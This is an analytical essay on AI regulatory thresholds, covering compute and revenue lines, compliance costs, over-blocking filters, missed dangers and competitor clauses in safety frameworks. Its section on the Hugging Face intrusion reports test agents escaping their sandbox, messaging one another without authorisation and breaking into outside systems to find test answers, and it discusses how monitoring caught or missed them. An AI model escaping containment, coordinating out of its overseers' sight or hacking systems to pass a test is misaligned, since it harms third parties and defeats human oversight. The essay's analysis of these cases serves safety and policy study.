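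It also matters whether the threshold is supposed to identify models that are "among the most advanced" or models "able to cause serious harm". The first standard is relative, so a model can stop meeting it because other companies build bigger ones, while the second is closer to absolute. Raising the threshold in step with the industry keeps the number of covered models manageable, but duties will still begin at the same level of danger only if society's defences improve at about the same rate.

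### How many models are above it?

Nobody has a complete list of training runs, so outsiders have to estimate how many models exceed the $10^{25}$ threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, searched for them among leading companies' recent releases, the top models in benchmark rankings and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. It examined every recent release from seven companies known to have enough hardware, including Google, OpenAI and ByteDance, and looked more briefly at others. This search should find most of the prominent models but will tend to miss those that companies use only internally. In April 2026 Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the coming months.

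Forecasts go much higher. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning estimate that between 103 and 306 models will exceed $10^{25}$ operations by the end of 2028. They modelled how training compute might be distributed across future releases, then counted the models above each threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 10 notable models above $10^{26}$, the threshold that several American states use, by 2026. It projects more than 200 by 2030, with the number more than doubling each year.

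These figures are the equivalent of the impact data that standard-setting panels see. They show how many models a given line would cover, and how quickly that number rises under a fixed line as training runs grow. They also have some of the same weaknesses. Like the New York study, a count at a hypothetical line assumes that the line doesn't affect anyone's behaviour, although a developer could choose to train just below it. A count also doesn't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. If 200 models are above the line and the extra duties cost €5 million for each, the total is €1 billion. The amount spent on harmless models would be €750 million if 150 of the models are harmless, but only €100 million if 20 are.

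Nor does the number of models determine the total cost, because some duties fall on a company once and others recur with every model. Suppose each developer pays €3 million a year for staff and procedures and another €1 million for each model. With 200 models, the annual cost is

$$3 \times 10 + 200 = 230 \quad \text{or} \quad 3 \times 80 + 200 = 440$$

million euros, depending on whether 10 developers or 80 made them. A forecast of developers would be at least as useful to a regulator as a forecast of models.

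### A second line, in dollars

California, New York and Illinois set their compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's and add a revenue threshold. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

California's law, SB 53, originally set its threshold by compute alone. According to its findings, $10^{26}$ operations captured only "highly resourced developers" spending hundreds of millions of dollars on their models. But a working group commissioned by the governor thought compute worked best as an "initial filter", an easy way to decide whom to examine more closely. In response, legislators added a revenue threshold of $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis,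 gives the reason as avoiding "undue burdens on smaller startups", and notes that Anthropic had recently referred to the same figure in its own proposal.

By September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with dropping a requirement for independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Neither explanation includes an estimate of the burden. The $500 million therefore looks like the result of a negotiation rather than an estimate of the revenue at which a company can afford to comply.

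The second analysis does show exactly what the revenue line spares a smaller developer. Anyone who trains a model above $10^{26}$ operations has to publish a short report with its release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts, and has to report serious safety incidents. A company above $500 million must also do the following:

- write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year;
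- publish summaries of its risk assessments for each new model, including how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models;
- give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California's reports go on a public website, while comparable EU disclosures go to regulators. A developer that worries about rivals may find public disclosure more burdensome, though California allows it to remove trade secrets.

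Revenue is an imperfect measure of which companies can bear these duties. A startup that has raised $2 billion from investors and earned $50 million from customers can pay for a risk framework much more easily than a company with $600 million in sales and no profit, but only the second has to write one. Counting affiliates' revenue at least prevents a large company from avoiding the duties by operating through a small subsidiary.

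Illinois kept the same two thresholds but increased the difference between the duties they impose. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's SB 315 as the first American law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), New York's law also limits its coverage to models whose compute cost more than $100 million.

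| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | $10^{25}$ | $10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ |
| Revenue line for the heaviest duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Independent annual audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What do the duties cost?

The burden of compliance consists of salaries, testing, audits, legal advice and delay. It excludes the penalties in the table, which a company that complies doesn't pay. Official documents are of limited help in estimating this burden. The Commission published its impact assessment for the AI Act in 2021, two years before negotiators agreed on the compute threshold, so the assessment can't include the cost of the duties that apply above it.

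Industry positions on SB 53 are weak evidence of how large its burden is. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two business associations, opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce would not accept it without amendments. Anthropic, which develops the kind of model the law covers, supported it. The opposition suggests that some businesses expected a burden large enough to oppose, but a company has the same reason to object whether compliance would cost it $2 million or $20 million.

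Some costs can't be known yet because the duties haven't begun. Illinois's audits start in January 2028, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, so any estimate of their cost before then is a forecast. Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* explains that developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the European market in August 2025 into compliance, so a survey of European spending in 2026 would leave out much of the work on those models.

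A good estimate would also exclude what developers would have done without the law. If a company spends $20 million a year on safety testing and would have spent $16 million anyway, the law costs it $4 million, and an estimate that counted the whole budget would be five times too high. California's legislators noted that developers had already promised to write safety protocols, and SB 53 lets a company publish its basic report inside a *system card*, the technical document that many developers release with a model. For a company that already publishes system cards, the basic report probably adds almost no work, while a newcomer could need weeks to produce one.

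Delaying a release may cost a company more than the paperwork does. If a new model would earn $3 million a day, a ten-day delay loses $30 million in sales. But if four-fifths of those customers keep paying for the company's older model during the delay, the loss is only $6 million. Users also lose by having to wait for the new model's improvements, and their loss won't appear in the company's accounts.

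Researchers could estimate this burden by asking developers on both sides of a threshold to record their hours and outside fees for each duty, starting before the duty takes effect. California's $500 million revenue threshold allows such a comparison, though companies above it differ from smaller ones in many other ways. Illinois allows a better comparison because researchers can follow the same developers from before the audits begin until after.

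### When a company raises the alarm as a precaution

Companies' own capability thresholds create a different burden, which falls largely on users. Evaluators are often unsure whether a model has reached a threshold. The California committee's July analysis quotes two examples from 2025. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning" level for cyberattacks, so a revised version might reach the critical level within months. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would put them at High in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has since treated some models as High in biology or cybersecurity as a precaution, without establishing that they had reached that level.

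Such a precaution produces false alarms by design. Under the expected-loss rule for passing scores, a company that considers a missed danger 19 times as bad as a false alarm should restrict a model with only a 5 per cent chance of being at the High level. Among models at exactly 5 per cent, 19 out of 20 restrictions would be unnecessary, but each decision would still have been right when the company made it. To show that OpenAI is too cautious, a critic therefore needs evidence of how much harm a false alarm does, as well as a list of models that turned out to be harmless.

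Much of that harm falls on legitimate researchers and defenders. The usual safeguards block certain requests or allow them only from users the company has vetted. Suppose people send a restricted model 100,000 questions about biology, 20 of them from someone planning harm. If the filter blocks 90 per cent of the harmful requests and 2 per cent of the others, it stops 18 harmful requests and about 2,000 legitimate ones, so roughly 99 per cent of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

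This would be true even if the model really were at the High level. In that case, the 2,000 blocked requests are a burden of protecting people, and a more accurate filter or quicker vetting could reduce it without moving the threshold. If the model could never have helped anyone build a weapon, the company was blocking those requests for almost no benefit, and the burden came from a false alarm. A virologist would make the same complaint about a refusal in both cases, so complaints alone can't show that OpenAI classified the model wrongly.

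Refusals differ in how much harm they do, so counting them doesn't measure the harm either. A security engineer who asks a model to find weaknesses in her own company's software may send much the same request as an attacker. If the model refuses, she might rephrase the question and lose a minute, switch to a weaker model and lose a day, or leave a serious flaw unrepaired. OpenAI could find out which outcome is typical by giving a random half of its vetted defenders unrestricted access for a few months and comparing how many flaws each half repaired. The comparison would take longer for biologists, because a blocked question may delay an experiment that would have taken a year to produce results.

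## Which dangers does an AI threshold miss?

Missed dangers are harder to notice than needless refusals, since a virologist can complain when a model refuses a harmless question. When a missed danger is discovered, people often say that the threshold failed without saying how. The bar exam can fail to protect clients in three ways, and each has a parallel in AI.

If unready candidates pass because the passing score is too low, the board can raise it, and the scores still mean what the board thought they meant. If the exam includes no drafting, some people who can't draft will pass almost wherever the board sets the passing score, so it has to change the exam. This omission is construct underrepresentation, which counts against validity even on Messick's condition. But if a student gives a client disastrous advice at a university law clinic before taking the exam, the state's protections began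 too late, and neither the exam nor its passing score is at fault.

### A line set too high

OpenAI deliberately set a high threshold. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is meant to prevent "severe harm", which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that could help a criminal do $2 billion of damage might therefore fall below the threshold. OpenAI relies on other safety measures for many lesser harms, and wants the worst risks to get attention in proportion to their size.

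Anyone who thinks $2 billion is too much to leave to those other measures is disputing what Kane calls the policy assumption, that the standard is reasonable for its purpose, and testing more models won't settle that dispute.

The descriptive assumption fails if a model can do what the High level describes but scores too low for OpenAI to place it there. Suppose that every model scoring above 70 on some test of cyberattacks is dangerous, no model below 70 is, and OpenAI has set its threshold at 80. The test itself is sound, because OpenAI could catch every missed model by lowering the threshold to 70, without any false alarms.

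### What training compute leaves out

Training compute is a less reliable measure, because its relation to danger changes. Developers keep finding better methods, so a model can do more than one trained with the same amount of compute two years earlier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best models have only a small lead over open ones that can run on a personal computer, and concludes that new capabilities are likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. Models that small usually take much less compute to train. A threshold might therefore cover the first model with a dangerous ability but not a smaller one that anybody can download a year later.

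This isn't necessarily a flaw in the measure. Let $c$ be the power of ten in a model's training compute, so that $c = 26$ means $10^{26}$ operations, and let $g$ be everything that makes the model more capable than its compute would suggest. Suppose a model is dangerous when

$$c + g \ge 26.$$

If $g$ rose by 0.5 a year for every model, a regulator could keep up by lowering the threshold at the same rate, which means dividing the permitted compute by about three each year.

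A threshold on $c$ can misclassify models of the same date when their $g$ differs. Suppose one model has $c = 25.5$ and $g = 0.2$, and another has $c = 25$ and $g = 1.2$. Their totals are 25.7 and 26.2, so only the second is dangerous, but any threshold low enough to include it also includes the first. The regulator can accept the false alarm or measure something else as well.

A compute threshold set between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed its more capable successor, which used less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the drop to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT releases had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and continuing that trend would have taken $10^{27}$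 operations.

But the comparison depends on what counts as training. Epoch AI counted only the final training run. It thought that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since OpenAI's research spending on compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A regulator could count the experiments too, but a failed experiment adds to the total without making the model more capable. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. So GPT-5 is good evidence that compute can rank two models in the wrong order, but not that compute no longer matters.

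Training compute also leaves out what happens after training. A model often does better when a developer or customer lets it work longer on a problem. For this reason, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports performance as a curve over different levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score. Training compute is the same at every point on that curve, even if the model is harmless at low effort and dangerous at high effort.

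Critics of size thresholds have long made a similar argument. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million to train. He warned in his veto message that a law for the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous or more so. His point about small models concerns dangers that a compute threshold leaves out. He was also making a claim about the law's effect on the public, which needs evidence about how people react to laws, and the message didn't include any. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute figure. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so perhaps it offers the public less assurance.

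The usual example of a small, specialised model is one trained on genetic or protein sequences. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a separate reporting threshold of $10^{23}$ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. This was sensible because lowering the general threshold to $10^{23}$ would have covered a great many ordinary chatbots. The separate threshold also took account of what a model was trained on, which is some of the information that a count of operations leaves out.

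### Would another measure miss less?

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed basing shared thresholds on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. If the model gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ to the $n$ words that actually come next, its perplexity is

$$(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{-1/n}.$$

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one-eighth would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ".

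Unlike compute, perplexity improves when developers find better ways to teach a model to predict text. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI calculated its published figures with its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. A perplexity threshold would therefore reflect improvements in training that a compute threshold misses, but both would miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, so much would still depend on the "other evaluations".

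Evaluations of dangerous capabilities come closer to the construct, but they can also be too narrow. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a risk gets High and Critical levels only if it meets five conditions, including that it can be measured. OpenAI put long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction, on a separate list for further research. This is reasonable, since a threshold requires a measure, but it means a danger can lack a threshold for reasons unrelated to how bad it is.

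### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. *Agents*, models that act over many steps without a person guiding each one, escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time, also took part.

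OpenAI published Sol's system card on 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face. In it, OpenAI treated Sol as High in cybersecurity but not Critical, because in tests Sol couldn't carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on well-defended targets. OpenAI's account of the incident gives no level for the research model.

At the High level, the framework required security controls during development, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against *misalignment* (a model doing things its developers didn't intend) for large-scale internal deployment. Only the Critical level required safeguards during development regardless of release plans. An internal test was not an external release, and arguably not a large-scale internal deployment. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had left its deployment safeguards off to measure the models' full cyber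 capabilities.

A model's level determines which safeguards it needs, but the company finds out the level by running the model without them. Driving examiners face the same problem, and in many places they use a car with a second brake pedal before they know whether the learner can drive. Before testing a model, a company could likewise decide how strongly to contain it based on what it might be able to do.

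Sol's High level may therefore have been correct, but the duties attached to it may have applied too late. It is less clear what went wrong with the research model. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to Sol, yet the first disclosure calls it "even more capable", which is another sign that size doesn't fully measure capability. One definition of Critical covers a model that can devise and execute novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. If the research model could do that, the framework already required safeguards during development, and the failure was that nobody had classified the model in time.

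It is also unclear which ability the company should have tested. The agents found a way to exchange messages and pool their work, and OpenAI thinks this let them achieve much more than any one of them might have alone. The agents that mainly drove the incident were also using an extremely large amount of reasoning effort. A test of single agents at ordinary effort could have measured them accurately and still missed most of the danger.

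The intrusion also fell far short of the framework's definition of severe harm, since the agents obtained limited private data from one company. By that definition, the threshold didn't miss a severe harm, though OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

More than a year earlier, the April 2025 blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already expressed moderate concern about the framework's thresholds, "especially for cyber", and pointed out that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

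OpenAI mostly responded by starting its protections earlier. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that its monitoring hadn't covered every training run and use of a model with tools. The company now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. It estimated that this monitoring would use roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is looser because it says that risk assessment "may" take place during development. None of these changes requires moving the High or Critical level.

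### Why are misses hard to count?

One well-documented intrusion shows that a miss is possible but not how common misses are. The obvious approach is to count disasters involving models that a threshold left alone, but disasters are rare. If they happen at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, independently of one another, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is

$$e^{-\lambda T}.$$

Three years without a disaster are weak evidence that a government has set its threshold low enough. If disasters happen once every five years on average, the chance of three years without one is $e^{-0.6}$, or 55 per cent. Even if they happen once a year on average, the chance is 5 per cent.

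Safeguards make the record even harder to interpret. Just as a licensing board never sees how the people it failed would have practised, a company seldom sees what a safeguarded model would have done without its safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Suppose a bare model would make such an attempt once in 1,000 runs, and a safeguarded one once in 100,000. In 20,000 runs, the bare model would make 20 attempts on average and the safeguarded one 0.2, so the safeguarded model would probably make none. That clean record would be good news about the safeguards, but little evidence of whether the model needed them.

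Misses also go unrecorded until somebody looks for them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations, but announced this only after OpenAI's disclosure. Outside reviews may also cover only part of the relevant period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. By OpenAI's account, agents had been leaving one another unauthorised messages since May and were still breaking into its internal systems on 19 July.

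A second search of the same records could give some idea of what both searchers had missed. Suppose a company's own reviewers find 12 escapes from test environments, an outside team finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The outsiders have found half of the company's 12, so if the two searches were independent, they probably found about half of all the escapes. That puts the total at

$$\frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20.$$

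The two teams found 16 escapes between them, which leaves about 4 that neither saw. The real number missed is probably higher, because an escape that is hard for one team to spot is usually hard for the other.

### Near misses and later tests

Escapes that do no damage are more common than disasters, so investigators have more cases to study. OpenAI had at least one such warning about six weeks before the intrusion. An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

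Better monitoring finds more near misses, which makes their number a less reliable measure of danger. If a company reports 5 escapes one year and 15 the next, its models may have become more dangerous or its monitoring may have improved. Running the new monitors over the first year's records would make the two counts easier to compare.

OpenAI has done something similar with the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had already used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. The replay may therefore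 have been unfairly easy, as Messick's reading test was for students who had already seen the passage.

A case from September is better evidence, because it was new. A model reached the live internet during training, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. It is still only one case, and escapes that the monitoring missed would not appear in such a report.

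Retesting a model can reveal a missed danger before anyone is harmed. In early August OpenAI thought that Astra, its next major model, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. By 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had concluded that it did. A regulator could also retest models that a threshold had not flagged. Suppose there are 400 such models, and evaluators test 40 at random, using more reasoning effort, better tools and several agents working together. If 2 of the 40 prove dangerous, the best estimate is that the threshold missed 20 models, but with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be as low as 3 or as high as 67.

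The evaluators should also repeat the original test on those two models. If the models pass again and fail only when several agents work together, the original test was too narrow. If their original scores were just under the threshold, and other models with similar scores also turn out dangerous, the threshold was probably too high.

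## How do AI thresholds and competition affect each other?

Some models fall below a threshold because nobody designed it to catch them, but developers may also keep models below it deliberately to avoid extra duties. A company can train a slightly smaller model, sell a little less, or keep the model out of a country. These choices affect the company's rivals and how many dangers the threshold misses. Competition also affects thresholds, because some AI companies have made the duties in their own frameworks depend on what their competitors do.

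### Forty-nine employees

In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen (2016) used data on all French firms between 1995 and 2007 to measure how firms respond to this threshold. They started from Robert Lucas's 1978 model, in which better managers run larger firms. Without a legal threshold, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases, but France has too many firms just below 50 employees and too few just above. Researchers can use this pattern to estimate how much growth managers give up to avoid the laws, and therefore how much the laws cost.

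The estimated cost is equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. For a firm with 100 employees who each cost €40,000 a year, that would be €92,000. The threshold clearly affects the size of firms, but the estimated loss to the whole economy depends on what is assumed about wages. Garicano and colleagues put the loss at 3.4 per cent of GDP, given how slowly French wages adjust, and at 1.3 per cent if wages were flexible. An earlier version of their paper, which used data from 2002 to 2007, put it below 1 per cent with flexible wages and above 5 per cent if wages could not fall.

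In that earlier version, Garicano and colleagues also found that small firms gained most from the laws, while workers lost most and large firms lost somewhat less. A size threshold can therefore protect small firms from competition while harming workers and large firms.

AI duties might distribute the costs differently, because many of them cost about the same whatever a company's size. Suppose a risk framework costs $10 million a year. That is 2 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, and 0.02 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. The duty helps companies below the threshold, hurts those just above it and barely affects the largest. Compared with the companies just above it, a threshold may therefore favour both startups and giants, so people who claim either may be right.

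### Has anything similar happened in AI?

Nobody seems to have found a comparable cluster of AI developers or models just below a legal threshold. This is weak evidence that developers ignore thresholds, because the laws are new and there are few cases to study. If about 8 models would normally fall just under $10^{25}$ operations, there could easily be 11 by chance. Outsiders also have to estimate training compute, and their errors may be larger than the gap between a model kept under the threshold and one that crossed it.

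The incentive to stay below California's revenue threshold is probably weak. Suppose the extra duties cost $5 million a year and a developer keeps 50 cents of each additional dollar of revenue. Holding revenue at $500 million is worthwhile only if the developer gives up less than

$$\frac{5}{0.5} = 10 \text{ million dollars}$$

in sales. A company whose revenue doubles every year would pass through that range in about ten days. A French manufacturer might stay at 49 employees for a decade.

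A compute threshold is easier to avoid. A developer that planned to use $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations could get under the European threshold by shortening the run by a tenth, and would probably lose little capability. It could also take advantage of the rules for counting compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some proposed rules, such as counting only end-to-end training or excluding discarded branches, would let developers leave out substantial parts of the development process. If a developer spends $0.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations on a "teacher" model, then $0.8 \times 10^{25}$ on a second model that learns from the teacher's answers, the second model exceeds the threshold only if the teacher counts towards its total. The paper favours counting teachers, as the European Commission does. It gives no evidence that any developer has used these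 methods to avoid a threshold.

Third Way notes that European officials can still designate a model for its capabilities even if its training compute is just under the threshold. A fall in training compute also doesn't prove that a developer is avoiding the threshold. Epoch AI attributed the fall between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 to a change in how OpenAI trained its models.

A developer can escape a law by moving abroad only if the law depends on where the developer is based. The EU's duties apply to models on the European market, so a French company gains little by moving to California if it still wants French customers. An American company can avoid the duties by withholding a model from Europeans. If developers withheld their models, European companies would have less choice and the remaining suppliers would face less competition. A late European launch is weak evidence that the EU's duties caused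 the delay, since copyright or privacy law could also have caused it. Researchers could compare delays for models just above and just below $10^{25}$ operations, because those other laws apply to both.

### A line for developers instead of models

The debate over AI regulation has mostly been about whether laws should apply to models or to their uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should instead apply to large developers.

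The intrusion into Hugging Face supports their proposal, because duties that begin at release would never have applied to the research model mainly responsible. A law that covered OpenAI as a company could have required monitoring from the start, before anyone knew how capable the model was. Many sensible duties, such as securing computers and giving employees a way to raise concerns, also belong to a company more than to any of its models. A developer can't escape these company-level duties by shortening one training run or getting more capability from the same compute.

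The first objection is Governor Newsom's point about small, specialised models. A law that covered only large developers would miss a dangerous biological model from a company with twenty employees, even if evaluators could easily detect the danger. A company's size is also a less direct sign of danger than compute, so the law would still cover a rich company that made only harmless models. And once people have downloaded a model, duties on its developer can do little about how they run it.

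A developer threshold is also a size threshold, like the French one. A large company could pay for a small laboratory's research without owning the laboratory, and a law that counted only affiliates' revenue would leave out the large company's.

The largest developers might also influence the rules in their favour. Lawfare describes a plan, under consideration in the US executive branch in 2026, for a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind every frontier developer with the force of law. Developers could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics fear either that the industry will capture the organisation or that its rules will be stifling. Both could happen at once if the largest members write rules that they can afford to follow and smaller members can't. Lawfare argues that careful design of the organisation's governance and its relationship with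 the supervising agency can guard against both dangers.

These objections apply to replacing model thresholds with developer thresholds, but much less to using both. A law could impose security and monitoring duties on every large developer and keep a separate threshold for biological models, whoever makes them.

### When a rival has no safeguards

Companies that write their own frameworks can't bind their rivals, a problem that legislators mostly don't have. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said that it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

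That last condition is weak when the rival has no safeguards at all. If OpenAI's filter blocks 90 per cent of harmful requests and the rival's model blocks none, OpenAI could weaken its filter to block only 10 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. The main limit on OpenAI is therefore the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks.

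OpenAI slowed down in the summer of 2026 without making the slowdown conditional on its rivals. According to Axios, it paused deployment-focused training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. No replacement seems to have appeared by December, so the existing framework's clause on rivals presumably still applies.

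Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic committed in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

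Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) describes the reason as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

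The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that some of the recommendations used to be unilateral commitments. Other unilateral commitments remain, including the company's existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such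 a model, or soon will, can make that argument. It will then delay until it can match their overall risk reduction.

This leaves out the situation that prompted the change, in which a competitor is close behind and careless. It also leaves out uncertainty. Suppose four competitors have highly capable models, and Anthropic has a 70 per cent chance of getting strong evidence that any one of them is safe. If these chances are independent, it will have the evidence for all four only

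$$0.7^4 \approx 24\%$$

of the time. In the other 76 per cent of cases the second promise doesn't apply, even if all four competitors are in fact safe. Anthropic may still choose to pause, and it says it would strongly consider doing so, but it hasn't promised to.

Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed the loss of the unilateral commitment among the company's failings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, relays his list and the reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who listed costly decisions the company had made, such as delaying the release of a model called Mythos. Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue, but they don't replace a pledge, because rivals and governments could have relied on the pledge in advance. ARI, which wants enforceable federal rules, says all three leading developers have walked back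 or worked around their safety commitments in the past two years.

The remaining promises may soon matter. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that in a 10 November filing Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold for automated research, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic didn't say in the filing which future models it meant or when they would arrive, so outsiders can't tell whether it will "imminently" have a highly capable model. They also can't tell whether it has a clear lead, and they would need to know both to check whether the first promise applies.

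The threshold requires AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, and for a plausible reason connected with automated research. Zinner reports METR's calculation that figures in Anthropic's private August report imply a factor of 1.97, just under the required doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

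### What do these provisions change?

A company under pressure from its rivals could raise its threshold, weaken the safeguards required above it, or stop saying that a model is dangerous. The provisions on competitors all affect the safeguards or the timing of a release. Anthropic's July revision is included for contrast because it changes the research threshold itself.

| Provision | Threshold | Safeguards or delay | Claim that a model is dangerous |
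|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause on rival releases | Unchanged | Safeguards may become weaker | Unchanged |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 reservation | Unchanged | May depend on other organisations | Unchanged |
| Anthropic's promises to delay | Unchanged | Apply only in some competitive situations | Unchanged |
| Anthropic's July 2026 revision | Harder to reach | Unchanged | No longer made in some cases |

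Under the July revision, Anthropic no longer counts the threshold as crossed if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slow it down so that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to detect the start of a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and doesn't mention rivals. France and Germany, by contrast, wanted to raise the EU's threshold partly to help local firms.

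A company responding to competition is more honest if it weakens its safeguards than if it raises its threshold. If OpenAI used its clause, a model would still count as High, and the company would have to say publicly that it was protecting the model less. The same model would no longer count as High if OpenAI raised the threshold instead. Anthropic likewise promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. When the argument that a model adds little risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report.

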